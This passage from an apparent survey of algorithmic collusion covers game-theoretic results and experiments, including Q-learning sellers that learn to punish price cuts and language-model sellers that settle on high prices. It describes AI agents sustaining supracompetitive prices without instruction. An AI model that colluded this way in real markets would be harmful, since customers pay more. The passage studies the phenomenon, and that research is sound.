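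Real agents will rarely see each other's full code. Duclaux and colleagues studied partial information by giving eight simple programs, including DupocBot, an uncertain signal about which program they faced. Each cooperated only if the signal made it confident enough that the rival was one it would cooperate with. When the programs required 80 per cent confidence, every equilibrium was mutual defection if the signal removed 47 per cent of the uncertainty about the rival's identity. At 48 per cent, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. These were toy programs, so the exact figures mean little for language models, but the results suggest that cooperation can appear quite suddenly as agents learn more about each other.

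In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), language-model agents see only a score for how similar the other player is to themselves, not its code. Such signals can lead agents to cooperate.

All these methods depend on the signal being hard to fake. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if an owner can always substitute a program that behaves differently but looks the same to the rival, the only outcomes of pure program equilibria are the pure equilibria of the original one-shot game, so transparency adds nothing. Testing a rival's program in advance has this weakness if the program can distinguish a test from the real interaction, as does reading its code if the owner can publish one program and run another.

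### Commitment through an algorithm

Reading a program is useful because the program will follow its code. In the earlier game with a third price, the threat to answer an undercut with Dump for ever was not credible, because once undercut, the shop would rather post Low. A program with that rule posts Dump anyway. The threat becomes effective if the rival knows about the rule and the owner cannot switch it off.

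An owner can also use commitment to demand the unequal split described earlier, in which A averages 12 and B averages 6.8. Suppose A's owner installs a program that posts Low on four days out of ten, and switches to Low permanently if B ever fails to post High. If B's owner is patient and has not yet chosen a program, B does best to comply. But B's owner can use the same strategy, and if both owners install such programs at once, each program will treat the other's Low as a deviation and the shops will be stuck at 6 each.

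*Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion* (Salcedo, 2015) studies firms that commit to their algorithms only for a while. Over time, a firm can learn what its rival's algorithm does and revise its own. Salcedo found that under certain conditions, the firms' joint profits are close to a monopolist's in every equilibrium. This result is much stronger than a folk theorem, which also allows ordinary competition as an equilibrium outcome.

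The two-price game helps explain this. Suppose both shops post Low, and shop A installs a program that copies B's last price. This costs A nothing as long as B stays at Low. Once B's owner works out what the program does, the owner knows that posting High will cost B 4 on the first day and gain it 4 on every later day. Raising the price is worthwhile if δ is at least 1/2, and keeping it there is worthwhile if δ is at least 5/8. Without access to A's code, B could only guess whether A would follow. Salcedo's result therefore depends on firms being able to decode each other's algorithms, and on those algorithms staying fixed long enough for the knowledge to be useful.

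In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) found that some online retailers can change their prices much more often than others and respond automatically to their rivals. In their model, which does not assume that anyone can read code, this difference can raise prices even if no firm tries to collude.

Suppose two sellers have no costs, and each sells 14 units, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price. If they choose prices at the same time, each charges 4.67 and earns 43.56. Now suppose the first seller sets its price each morning, and the second has a program that immediately responds with its most profitable price. The first seller knows that if it charges less, the program will too, so it sets a price of 5. The program responds with 4.75. The first seller earns 43.75 and the second earns 45.13, while customers pay more to both.

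The program is only doing what is profitable at that moment, which is the ordinary competitive reaction that Arslan and colleagues subtracted in their forced-deviation tests. Prices rise because the slow seller can rely on this reaction. The fast seller needs to see only its rival's price, and the slow seller needs to know roughly how the program responds, which it could learn from experience.

Agents can also commit through a third party. In *CoopEval* (2026), language-model agents propose and vote on contracts, or on mediators that can act for agents that delegate to them. In most of the games, at least one proposal won unanimous approval 70 to 90 per cent of the time. One well-designed proposal was often enough to establish cooperation, especially with contracts. The contract then provides the enforcement, so the agents do not need to read each other's code or punish anyone themselves.

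### Choosing a learning rule

Owners often deploy programs that keep learning, so they choose a learning rule rather than a fixed strategy. *Efficient Learning Equilibrium* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2004) defines a *learning equilibrium* as a set of learning rules, one for each owner, such that no owner could do better by deploying a different rule. Two programs may reach an equilibrium of the game they are learning without their rules forming a learning equilibrium, because either owner could have earned more by deploying a program designed to exploit the other.

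In *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, Clifton and Riché explain that in some of the games Brafman and Tennenholtz considered, the owners work out a cooperative plan and then deploy programs that enforce it. The programs can check each other's actions against the plan. Clifton and Riché consider programs that have to learn about their environment as they go, so they have no finished plan to check against. Instead, the owners agree on a *welfare function*, a formula that ranks outcomes for the players as a group, such as the sum of their payoffs. Each program learns to maximise this function.

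In the simpler version, each program can verify at every step whether the other is following the agreed learning rule. Time is divided into blocks. If the rival followed the rule throughout the last block, the program spends the next one learning and playing the cooperative policy. Otherwise, it spends the block learning and playing a policy that keeps the rival's payoff low, and then reconsiders. The blocks must be long enough for the programs to learn both policies accurately, because a badly learned punishment may not deter the rival. Clifton and Riché prove that this is a learning equilibrium under several technical conditions. They avoid permanent punishment, although it would also work.

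Verification may not be possible, so they also tested programs that must infer the rival's learning rule from its actions. Each program compares how well the rival's recent behaviour is explained by learning to maximise the agreed welfare function and by learning to do something else, and it punishes the rival if the second explanation fits sufficiently better. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two such programs learned to cooperate. When one of them played an ordinary learner that pursued only its own payoff, the program punished the learner, and both ended up defecting.

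This is another case of imperfect monitoring, with a learning rule in place of a price. A strict test will sometimes lead a program to punish a rival that is learning honestly but slowly, and loosening the test lets a rival cheat more without being punished. In the basic experiments, the programs also had information about how fast a cooperative rival would learn, which would be hard to get for a competitor's software. The owners must also agree on the welfare function before their programs interact.

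## How agents settle on one equilibrium without talking

Clifton and Riché's programs start with a welfare function their owners have agreed on. Two competing shops have no such agreement to help them choose among the equilibria of the two-price game, which include High every day, the unequal split of 12 and 6.8, and Low every day.

An equilibrium works only if both players expect the same one. Suppose shop A follows grim trigger while shop B expects ordinary competition. On the first day A posts High, B posts Low and A earns 2. A then posts Low forever, so both earn 6 a day, although B would have posted High if it had known A's rule. Two shops that both want high prices can also fail to keep them. If A follows the plan that gives it 12 and B follows grim trigger, B will treat A's first planned Low as an undercut and punish it.

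### Focal points

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling studied how people coordinate without talking. He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two had not arranged a place or time. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Eleven o'clock would have worked just as well if both had picked it, but noon stood out, and each person could expect the other to notice that. Schelling called such a choice a *focal point*.

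In the two-price game, High for both is an obvious candidate because it treats the shops equally and gives them the largest total profit. With hundreds of possible prices, the shops may need another cue to settle on one, such as a round number or yesterday's price.

*Sticky Collusion* (2026) reports two small pilot experiments in which language-model sellers seem to have used numbers like these. In the first, new sellers opened near the price ceiling they were given, which was above the monopoly price, so the price rose when one of them replaced a colluding seller. In the second, five sellers asked the same price every hour. After the experimenters erased the sellers' memory and chat, the sellers read the last price in the public trade record and kept asking it for the remaining ten hours. In four of the five sessions, that price was close to the competitive level or below it, so a focal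 price need not be high.

Once each of Schelling's two strangers expects the other at Grand Central, neither has a reason to go anywhere else. In the two-price game, the shops can use a focal point to predict each other's price, but it does not make undercutting unprofitable.

### How sure a seller has to be

Even when High is the obvious plan and grim trigger would protect it, a seller may doubt that its rival will post High too. To measure this risk, economists assume the rival follows either grim trigger or the rule "always post Low". They then calculate how likely the rival must be to follow grim trigger for the seller to do better with grim trigger than with always posting Low.

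If the rival follows grim trigger, a seller that does the same earns 5 less on the first day than one that always posts Low, and 4 more on every later day. Its total gain is 4δ/(1 − δ) − 5. If the rival always posts Low, the seller earns 2 instead of 6 on the first day and the same afterwards, so it loses 4. With *p* for the probability that the rival follows grim trigger, grim trigger is at least as good when

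*p*[4δ/(1 − δ) − 5] ≥ 4(1 − *p*).

At δ = 0.6 the expression in square brackets is 1, so *p* must be at least 4/5, or 0.80. At δ = 0.9 the expression is 31, so *p* only has to be at least 4/35, or about 0.11. Grim trigger is an equilibrium at both values of δ, since both are above 5/9, but at δ = 0.6 a seller has to be quite sure of its rival before it risks playing High.

Unlike the threshold of 5/9, the required probability also depends on how much a seller loses when its rival undercuts it. If the undercut seller earned −6 instead of 2, the required probability at δ = 0.9 would rise from 0.11 to 0.28.

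When the required probability is at most 1/2, cooperation is *risk-dominant*, meaning that grim trigger is a best reply to a rival that is equally likely to follow either rule. In the two-price game, this happens when δ is at least 9/13, or about 0.69.

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, tested how well this measure predicts what people do. They pooled data from 15 papers, in which 2,415 people made 157,170 choices in prisoner's dilemmas. Each person played several games, and in most of them each round had a known probability of being the last. By the seventh game, people cooperated in the first round 14 per cent of the time when no equilibrium could sustain cooperation and 49 per cent of the time when one could. Risk dominance separated the games a little better: people cooperated 16 per cent of the time when cooperation was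 not risk dominant and 56 per cent of the time when it was. By the fifteenth game, the figures for risk dominance were 20 and 63 per cent.

When cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, people cooperated about as rarely as in a game played once. So experienced players would probably post Low in the two-price game at δ = 0.6, even though grim trigger is an equilibrium there.

Risk dominance doesn't guarantee cooperation either. In two of the experiments δ was 0.875 and the required probabilities were about 0.05 and 0.35, so cooperation was risk-dominant in both. People cooperated 86 per cent of the time in the first and only about a third in the second, where a lone cooperator lost much more. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that cooperation is common only when it is very robust to doubts about the other player.

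People also revised those doubts with experience. Someone whose last partner had cooperated in the first round was 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the first round of the next game, usually with a different partner. Two groups with the same payoffs could therefore end up in different equilibria because of a few early encounters.

In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2023) ran Q-learning programs through games of the same kind, with twelve combinations of payoffs and discount factors. The programs did not cooperate when grim trigger was not an equilibrium, and they cooperated less as the required probability rose. They also cooperated less readily than people. At a required probability of 0.38 they cooperated less than 3 per cent of the time, and they did not exceed 60 per cent under any combination. A Q-learning program has no explicit belief about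 its rival, but it learns from a rival that is still experimenting, which may be why the required probability also predicts its cooperation. The researchers found that the same factors had little effect on ChatGPT, though their 2023 results are weak evidence about current models.

### Unequal terms

The players may also disagree about how to share the gains. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, one player can use a strategy that fixes a relation between the two players' long-run profits, whatever the other does. They called some of these strategies *extortionate*. In the two-price game, a seller could use the following rule, which depends only on yesterday's prices.

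| Yesterday (seller, rival) | Chance that the seller posts High today |
|---|---|
| High, High | 84% |
| High, Low | 12% |
| Low, High | 68% |
| Low, Low | 0% |

Over many days, the average profits then satisfy

seller's profit − 6 = 2 × (rival's profit − 6).

The seller therefore gains twice as much over the competitive profit as its rival. To see why, take the chance of High in any row and subtract 1 if the seller posted High yesterday. The result is the expected change in the seller's behaviour from one day to the next, and the rule makes it equal to

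0.04 × [(seller's profit yesterday − 6) − 2 × (rival's profit yesterday − 6)].

After both post High, for example, the change is 0.84 − 1 = −0.16, and the formula gives 0.04 × (4 − 8) = −0.16. A seller cannot keep moving towards High or Low forever, so these changes average zero in the long run. The expression in square brackets must therefore also average zero, which gives the relation between the profits.

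The rival does best by always posting High, which earns it 8.48 a day while the seller earns 10.95. A larger number in place of the 2 in the relation makes the terms harsher for the rival. If the number is 1, the two sellers earn the same on average, and tit-for-tat is one of the rules that does this.

A rival can refuse these terms by always posting Low, which leaves both sellers with 6. Press and Dyson compared the situation to an ultimatum. The extortioner also has to stick to its rule. If its rival posted High every day regardless, the extortioner could earn 15 by always posting Low, so this pair of strategies is not an equilibrium.

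Researchers later found that extortion does badly once it becomes common. When two extortioners meet, each one's rule requires it to gain twice as much as the other, which is possible only if both earn 6. Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze showed in 2013 that extortionate strategies are therefore not stable in a population where successful strategies spread. In the same year, Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin found that evolution in large populations favours *generous* strategies, which accept the larger share of the loss when cooperation breaks down. In a 2014 experiment, Christian Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski had people play against programs of both kinds. The extortionate programs earned more than their human opponents, but people cooperated less with them, so they earned less than the generous programs.

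Axelrod's tournaments also show how much a strategy's success depends on its opponents. The first, as Dal Bó and Fréchette describe it, had 14 participants and a known last round, while the second had 62 entries and a random ending. Tit-for-tat won both, although it never outscores its opponent in a match. Axelrod noted that a more forgiving rule, tit-for-two-tats, would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. When someone entered it in the second, it came 24th. In 2015, Amnon Rapoport, Darryl Seale and Andrew Colman argued that tit-for-tat's success depended on the format and scoring as well as the mix of entrants.

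### Copies of one model

Two shops whose agents use the same language model may have matching expectations from the start. If the model tends to follow grim trigger, both agents will too, and *p* is close to 1. That would be enough for cooperation even at δ = 0.6, provided each agent also expects its rival to behave as it does.

Experiments with simpler programs suggest that a shared origin helps agents settle on one equilibrium. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang paired Q-learning pricing programs after training in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026). Programs that had trained together, or started from identical random settings, could get more than 80 per cent of the way from competitive to monopoly profit with little or no further learning. Two programs that had trained separately could earn less than the competitive profit if neither adapted to the other. A shared origin isn't essential,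 though, since *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) describes language models of different sizes settling on a high price, with the smaller model following the larger.

*LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) models another way for sellers to reach high prices, without threats. In each round, a shared language model is in a hidden High mode with probability θ and otherwise in a Low mode. Two sellers separately receive recommendations, each of which matches the mode with probability ρ (the *output fidelity*), and follow them. From time to time, the provider retrains the model on the sellers' results. θ rises if sellers that posted High earned more on average than those that posted Low, and falls otherwise.

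In their main example, the sellers earn 3 each if both post High and 2 each if both post Low. A seller that undercuts earns 3.5, and its victim earns 1.5. Suppose θ is 1/2 and the sellers receive the same recommendation with probability *m*. Sellers that post High then earn 1.5 + 1.5*m* on average, and sellers that post Low earn 3.5 − 1.5*m*. High looks better when *m* is above 2/3, which requires ρ to be above about 0.79. For a profit of 2*r* each from High and 2 each from Low, with *r* between 1 and 2, Cao and Hu derive the general threshold

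ρ = ½[1 + √((2 − *r*)/*r*)].

Below the threshold, θ falls to 0 from any starting point and prices become competitive. Above it, the result depends on where θ starts. At ρ = 0.85, θ falls to 0 if it starts below 0.15 and otherwise settles at about 0.85, where both sellers post High in about 61 per cent of rounds. If ρ is exactly 1, θ rises to 1 from any starting point between 0 and 1.

Retraining less often makes high prices more likely when θ starts above the dividing line, because the provider then compares profits over more rounds and makes fewer mistakes. Cao and Hu ran 20 simulations for each of several retraining schedules, starting from θ = 1/2 with ρ = 0.85. High prices prevailed in 15 per cent of runs with retraining after every round and in all runs with retraining after every 64 rounds.

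The result depends on both sellers sharing the same hidden mode in each round. If the model drew a separate mode for each seller, one seller's recommendation would carry no information about the other's. High would then earn 0.5 less than Low on average, and θ would fall to 0 however high ρ was. The two recommendations must therefore be correlated, even if both sellers tend to be told High.

Cao and Hu argue that owners raise ρ when they reduce the randomness in a model's output to make it more consistent. But reducing randomness makes the answer to a single prompt repeatable, and two shops will usually send different prompts. Fish and colleagues found that even small changes in wording can affect prices. Two shops' recommendations might still vary together if both prompts contained the same news or wholesale costs.

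The sellers must also follow advice to post High, even though in the example a seller earns 0.5 more by posting Low, whatever its rival posts. High looks better in the training data only because sellers that receive High usually have rivals that received it too. Cao and Hu cite evidence that people tend to follow algorithmic advice, and they treat occasional overrides as a lower ρ. That works for random overrides, but a seller could ignore only the High recommendations, and nothing in the model would punish it. More generally, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) notes that firms may use a shared signal in different ways. For instance, drug companies with the same algorithm would not all pursue its top-ranked compound, because only one could patent it.

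Retraining is another weak point. Cao and Hu note that several providers collect users' conversations by default, and suggest that a user's continued use of a recommendation can indicate that it was profitable. But a provider trains its model on far more than pricing data, so sellers' profits may have little influence on θ.

The sellers in this model also ask for advice without mentioning past prices, a limit that Cao and Hu acknowledge. Neither seller can therefore respond to a price cut, so the high prices are not collusion enforced by punishment. The abstract of the revised paper, *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture* (Cao and Hu, 2026), replaces "collusion" with "supracompetitive pricing", which fits the model better.

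### Acting alike and coordinating

Two copies of a pricing agent that add the same markup to the same cost will post the same price even if each ignores the other. They are coordinating only if each one's price depends on what it expects the other to do. An experimenter could test this by giving one copy a different rival, or different information about its rival, and checking whether its price changes. If it doesn't, the copies aren't coordinating, and another seller could undercut them without provoking a response.

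*Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) models firms that use predictions about each customer to set individual prices. In the model, customers do worse when the firms' predictions are more closely correlated. As customers become more sensitive to price, firms have more reason to accept less accurate predictions in exchange for coordination. A firm that chooses a worse model because its rivals use it is coordinating through its choice of software, even if the programs don't respond to one another.

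Being alike can also hurt players when they need to do different things. Suppose two laboratories' programs each need a whole server for an hour, and one has to let the other go first. *The Symmetry Trap* proves that in symmetric games of this type, learning agents that start identical end up choosing at random with the same probabilities, so they sometimes clash. Two identical pricing programs would have similar trouble reaching the split of 12 and 6.8, because they would have no way to settle which gets the 12.

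## Whether learning algorithms come to punish

Sellers enforce collusion if each would respond to a price cut by the other in a way that makes the cut unprofitable. A price record may never show how they would respond, so high prices alone do not establish that collusion is enforced.

In an early experiment, Waltman and Kaymak (2008) had Q-learning programs choose how much to produce. The programs produced less than competing firms would, which raised the price, and the researchers called this collusion. But Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues point out in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) that output fell even further when the programs had no memory and counted only the current round's profit. Such programs cannot punish each other or be deterred by future losses.

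Several things can look like enforced collusion in a price record.

| Lookalike | What happens |
|---|---|
| Incomplete learning | A program stops experimenting before it has found out that undercutting pays. |
| Fixed habit | A program always adds the same markup, whatever its rival does. |
| Correlated exploration | Two programs change their prices in step, so each mostly sees rounds in which both were high or both were low. |
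| Deterrence without punishment | A program avoids undercutting because it lost money that way in the past, but it would not respond if its present rival undercut it. |

Incomplete learning can come from a poor model of the market as well as from too little practice. Calvano and colleagues cite Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2015) on pricing systems that ignore competitors when they estimate demand. These systems underestimate how strongly customers react to price, so they charge too much, a result the researchers call "collusion by mistake".

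If no seller would respond to a price cut, a seller that matched its rival's high price could usually gain by undercutting that rival. A forced-deviation test can reveal this.

### How the programs learned

Calvano and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind. Their Q-learning programs keep a table with one estimate for each action in each situation. After every round, a program updates only the estimate for the action it has just taken:

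new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the new situation).

The *learning rate* α is the weight on the latest experience. Suppose a program in the two-price game has α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, and both shops posted High yesterday. Its estimate for posting Low today is 190 in total discounted profit. It posts Low, earns 15 and reaches a situation where its highest estimate is 170. The new estimate for Low is 0.85 × 190 + 0.15 × (15 + 0.95 × 170), or about 188. The estimate fell even though the program earned the highest profit in the table, because undercutting led to a bad situation. In this way, a program can learn to avoid undercutting without representing its rival.

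In the experiment, two sellers of similar products each had a cost of 1 per unit. The first seller's sales were

q₁ = e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices and the final 1 represents customers who buy neither product. With this demand, competing sellers charge about 1.47 and earn 0.22 each, while a monopolist owning both products would charge about 1.92 and earn 0.34 on each.

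The programs chose among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price, and remembered only the previous round. Each therefore faced 225 situations and kept 3,375 estimates. They chose prices at random at first, but the chance of a random choice declined steadily and, in the main version, was below 2 per cent after a million rounds. The researchers ran 1,000 pairs of programs until the programs' strategies settled, by the same test that Calzolari and colleagues later used. Below, Δ stands for profit on the same scale, from 0 per cent for competition to 100 per cent for monopoly.

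The average Δ was 85 per cent in the main version and stayed between 70 and 90 per cent when the researchers varied the learning rate and the amount of experimentation. The pairs earned these profits in different ways. In 28 per cent of them, both agents settled on the same price and charged it in every round, while other pairs kept two different prices or moved through a cycle of prices.

Calvano and colleagues also tested cases where punishment could not work. Programs with no memory earned little more than the competitive profit, and so did impatient programs. At δ = 0.35, Δ was 16 per cent, and the spacing of the available prices could account for up to 12 percentage points of that. At even lower values of δ, profit unexpectedly rose a little, which the researchers attribute to a side effect of δ on learning speed. Apart from that rise, these comparisons make it unlikely that habit alone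 explains the high prices in the main version.

### A forced price cut

The researchers then forced one program in each trained pair to cut its price for one round. Its rival kept following its learned strategy, and the first program returned to its own in the next round.

Among pairs that had settled on the same constant price, the most common price was 1.78. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price from that level, its rival cut its own by about 13 per cent in the next round, to roughly 1.54, whether the forced cut had been large or small. The deviator moved to just above its rival's price, which meant a rise of 9 per cent if it had been forced down to 1.43 and a further cut of 11 per cent if it had been forced down only to 1.74. Both programs then raised their prices gradually, usually returning to the old level within five to seven rounds. The forced cut reduced the deviator's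 discounted profit by 3 to 4 per cent on average and was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases.

The response to small cuts is the best evidence of punishment. By the demand formula, a seller maximizing only today's profit would lower its price by about 1 per cent if its rival moved from 1.78 to 1.74, and by about 9 per cent if the rival moved to 1.43. The programs cut by 13 per cent in both cases. Ordinary competition could explain much of the response to the large cut but almost none of the response to the small one. A system that was only drifting back to its usual price would also not lower its price further before returning.

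The pattern resembles Abreu's stick and carrot, but it is milder and ends more slowly. Prices stay above the competitive level even during the price war. Grim trigger never appeared. *Q-Learning to Cooperate* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2018), an earlier draft on the prisoner's dilemma, explains that programs that experiment tend to avoid grim trigger because a single random defection leaves both programs defecting until further experiments happen to restore cooperation.

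High prices also survived many changes to the market. Δ was 64 per cent with three sellers and 56 per cent with four. When an additional seller entered and left the market at random, Δ was still just under 60 per cent, although punishments were mild and a sizeable share of price cuts were profitable. Even in this one study, prices could stay well above the competitive level when the threat of punishment had weakened.

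### Taking turns

Timo Klein's *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (2021) reports a similar experiment in which two Q-learning sellers take turns setting prices. Each price stays fixed for two rounds, and the seller whose turn it is responds only to its rival's current price. With few prices to choose from, the sellers often settled on a constant high price, and a forced cut led to a price war followed by a gradual recovery. With more prices available, they more often cycled, undercutting each other step by step until one jumped back to a high price. Average prices in these cycles were still above the competitive level. Because undercutting is a normal part of the cycles, it is harder to say what counts as a deviation.

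Taking turns may make coordination easier, because a seller knows that its rival cannot change its price before the seller responds. Calvano and colleagues question whether turn-taking is a suitable assumption for software that can change prices very quickly.

### Learning time and what was learned

In *Artificial Collusion* (2022), Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel examined how the algorithm works and saw no immediate reason for alarm. They questioned how long the programs take to learn and whether the result should be called collusion.

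Learning is slow. With settings in the middle of the range that Calvano and colleagues tested, the programs needed 850,000 rounds on average. That would take 97 years if two shops changed their prices every hour, or about 19 months if they changed them every minute. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise long before learning is complete, and that firms could train their programs in a simulation first. Their own test limits the second reply. When they gave trained programs new partners, Δ fell from 85 to about 20 per cent. It then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, but to a somewhat lower level.

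The programs learned strategies that were close to an equilibrium but did not always form one. In about half of the 1,000 pairs, both programs were playing a best response to each other in the situations they reached. On average, a program could have gained only 0.2 per cent by switching strategy. Very few pairs were in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, so a program that chose its strategy again after every round might not have carried out all of its punishments. Once their learning stops, these programs carry them out anyway, like the shop whose software is committed to posting Dump.

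Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, offer another explanation: apparent collusion could come from too little exploration instead of sophisticated strategies. They simulated programs that buy and store a good, with batteries as their example. A program that has seldom tried undercutting against its rival's current strategy may have a badly outdated estimate of what undercutting earns. This objection does not hold for the main version of Calvano and colleagues' experiment, where the forced cuts showed that undercutting really was unprofitable. However, the forced cuts do not show how the programs would behave with much more experimentation.

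In *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, Andréa Epivent and Xavier Lambin (2024) dispute that a price war is evidence of punishment. They point out that a price war can also follow when one program raises its price, although this helps its rival and gives the rival no reason to punish. Calvano and colleagues' own map of one pair's strategies fits this account, since from any pair of prices other than the usual one, both programs first moved to low prices and then climbed back. The programs may simply have learned that unfamiliar situations lead to low prices.

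This makes it harder to claim that the programs punish cheating specifically. But a program that responds to every surprise with low prices still makes undercutting unprofitable, so the price war that follows counts as punishment. This response also makes the programs fragile, because a harmless change can start a price war.

### Learning in step

Arslan and colleagues proposed spontaneous coupling as the reason persistent partners keep prices high. The idea comes from *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* by Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza (2022). As a simplified case, suppose two identical programs play the two-price game with no memory, no weight on future earnings and no random experiments. Each starts with an estimate of 12 for both prices, which is too high, and has a learning rate of 0.1. Both try Low, earn 6 and lower their estimate for Low to 11.4. High now looks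 better, so both switch to it and earn 10, which gradually lowers their estimate for High until Low looks better again. Once they have played Low four times, their estimate for it has fallen to 9.94. Their estimate for High can't fall below 10 while both post High, so they stay there.

Neither program observes what it would earn by undercutting, because they always move together. If their learning then stopped, either could earn 15 a day by switching to Low, while the other kept posting High. Similarly, when Calvano and colleagues gave their programs high initial estimates and turned off random experiments, the programs learned to collude almost perfectly.

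How the programs update their estimates affects the prices they reach. Kasberger and colleagues report that Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2024) compared programs that update only their estimate for the action they took with programs that also update their estimates for the actions they did not take. Prices quickly became competitive with the second method. In the example, such a program would work out after its first day at High that Low would have earned 15, and would switch.

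### High prices without threats

So far, the explanations for high prices other than punishment have involved algorithms that fail to find the most profitable action. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024), Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues show that high prices can also arise when neither seller makes threats and both pursue their own profit.

In their model, the first seller uses a *no-regret* learning algorithm. In the long run, this algorithm earns on average at least as much as the best single price would have earned against the rival's actual prices. The second seller then chooses a profitable policy against this learner. That policy can be to draw prices at random from a fixed distribution, regardless of what the learner does.

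Suppose one customer a day buys from the cheaper seller, will pay at most 10, and costs nothing to serve. The second seller posts 10 with probability 0.55 and 5 with probability 0.45. The learner can sensibly either post 4.99 and always make the sale, earning about 5 a day, or post 9.99 and make the sale on 55 per cent of days, averaging about 5.5 a day. It therefore learns to post 9.99. The second seller makes the remaining sales at 5, averaging 2.25 a day. The customer pays an average of about 7.74, although ordinary competition would push the price close to zero.

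The second seller could earn more on a single day by posting 9.98. But if it did so every day, the learner would come to undercut it, leaving it with almost nothing. The lottery avoids this because its prices are unpredictable and sometimes low, which makes a high price attractive to the learner.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices well above the competitive level arise with any no-regret algorithm, as long as the second seller earns at least what it would from pricing at random. If a test forced the learner to cut its price, the cut would not raise its profit, just as in enforced collusion, but the second seller would not respond. An experiment must therefore measure the second seller's response as well as the learner's profit. The learner's eventual reaction to a steady price of 9.98 could count as punishment under a broad definition, but the learner would react the same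 way to any profitable opportunity and is not protecting an agreed price.

### Folk theorems for learners

Two recent papers extend the folk theorems to players that learn, though the conditions are demanding.

*The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024, revised 2026) considers programs that learn independently and remember a fixed number of recent rounds. Its main results assume that players see each other's actions perfectly and that δ is close to 1. They also require a *strict* subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which any departure causes a loss rather than just failing to gain. With a long enough memory, payoffs in such equilibria can come arbitrarily close to any feasible payoffs above the minmax value, calculated using only punishments without randomisation.

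For Q-learning, they prove that programs whose estimates start close enough to those of such an equilibrium, and whose learning steps are small enough, will keep playing its strategies with probability as close to 1 as desired. In the two-price game, for example, two programs whose tables already contain grim trigger would probably keep it at any δ above 5/9.

The theorem therefore shows that learning need not destroy an existing threat, but not that programs starting from random prices will discover one. Always posting Low is also a strict equilibrium of the two-price game, so competition is stable by the same reasoning. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues describe collusion as an inherent feature of learning among several agents. That seems too strong, because they do not determine how large the range of suitable starting points is. The size of that range would indicate how likely the programs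 are to reach each equilibrium.

They prove a similar result for *policy-gradient* methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly instead of estimating values. Here the guarantee covers only behaviour in situations that can occur when everyone follows the equilibrium. If two strategies differ only in how they respond to a deviation that never happens, they earn the same profit, so learning does not favour the one with the threat. This resembles the problem with Abreu and Rubinstein's machines, whose owners could delete any punishment the machines never used.

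*Algorithmic collusion and a folk theorem from learning with bounded rationality* (Cartea, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studies a different kind of learner, based on *smooth fictitious play*. In its basic form, each player predicts its rivals' next actions from their past behaviour and chooses the best reply, with occasional mistakes. The paper's theorem covers *potential games*, in which a single function tracks every player's gain from changing its own action. The two-price game is a potential game.

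Cartea and colleagues show that, with perfect monitoring and enough memory, enough patience and few enough mistakes, the players have a non-zero probability of learning strategies whose average payoffs are close to any feasible, individually rational target. These strategies form an approximate subgame-perfect equilibrium, so their threats are at least nearly credible. Cartea and colleagues conclude that competition authorities are right to be concerned. But the probability may be very small, and the theorem applies to every target in the range, including outcomes barely better than the minmax value.

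### Learning algorithms and people

In the prisoner's dilemma, a program that remembers one round has only four situations to respond to, so researchers can see exactly which threats it has learned. In the 2026 version of their paper, Kasberger and colleagues compared Q-learning programs with people in laboratory experiments, including 240 new participants. Players got 25 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the other player got 12. The researchers varied the discount factor and the reward for mutual cooperation.

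The table shows how often each group cooperated when δ was 0.9 or 0.95. Programs with "less" experimentation tried each action in each situation about 20 times at random, as in Calvano and colleagues' main version, and those with "more" tried it about 1,000 times. The required probability, introduced in the previous section, is how sure a player has to be that its rival follows grim trigger.

| δ | Reward | Required probability | People | Programs, less experimentation | Programs, more experimentation |
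|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 32 | 0.22 | 36% | 9% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 32 | 0.10 | 52% | 38% | 8% |
| 0.90 | 40 | 0.09 | 80% | 39% | 20% |
| 0.90 | 48 | 0.06 | 89% | 66% | 81% |
| 0.95 | 40 | 0.05 | 83% | 55% | 85% |
| 0.95 | 48 | 0.03 | 88% | 60% | 91% |

With less experimentation, the programs cooperated less than people in every game, though in some the difference could have been due to chance. The highest rate, 66 per cent, is slightly above the maximum of 60 per cent given in the paper's summary. The gap between people and programs was especially large when cooperation was riskier. At δ = 0.75 and a reward of 40, people cooperated 60 per cent of the time and programs less than 1 per cent.

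The last two columns bear on Abada and Lambin's argument. In the first three games, most or much of the cooperation disappeared when the programs experimented more, which suggests it had depended on incomplete learning. In the other three, more experimentation increased cooperation. So better learning can remove accidental cooperation when the incentives are modest and strengthen cooperation when they are large.

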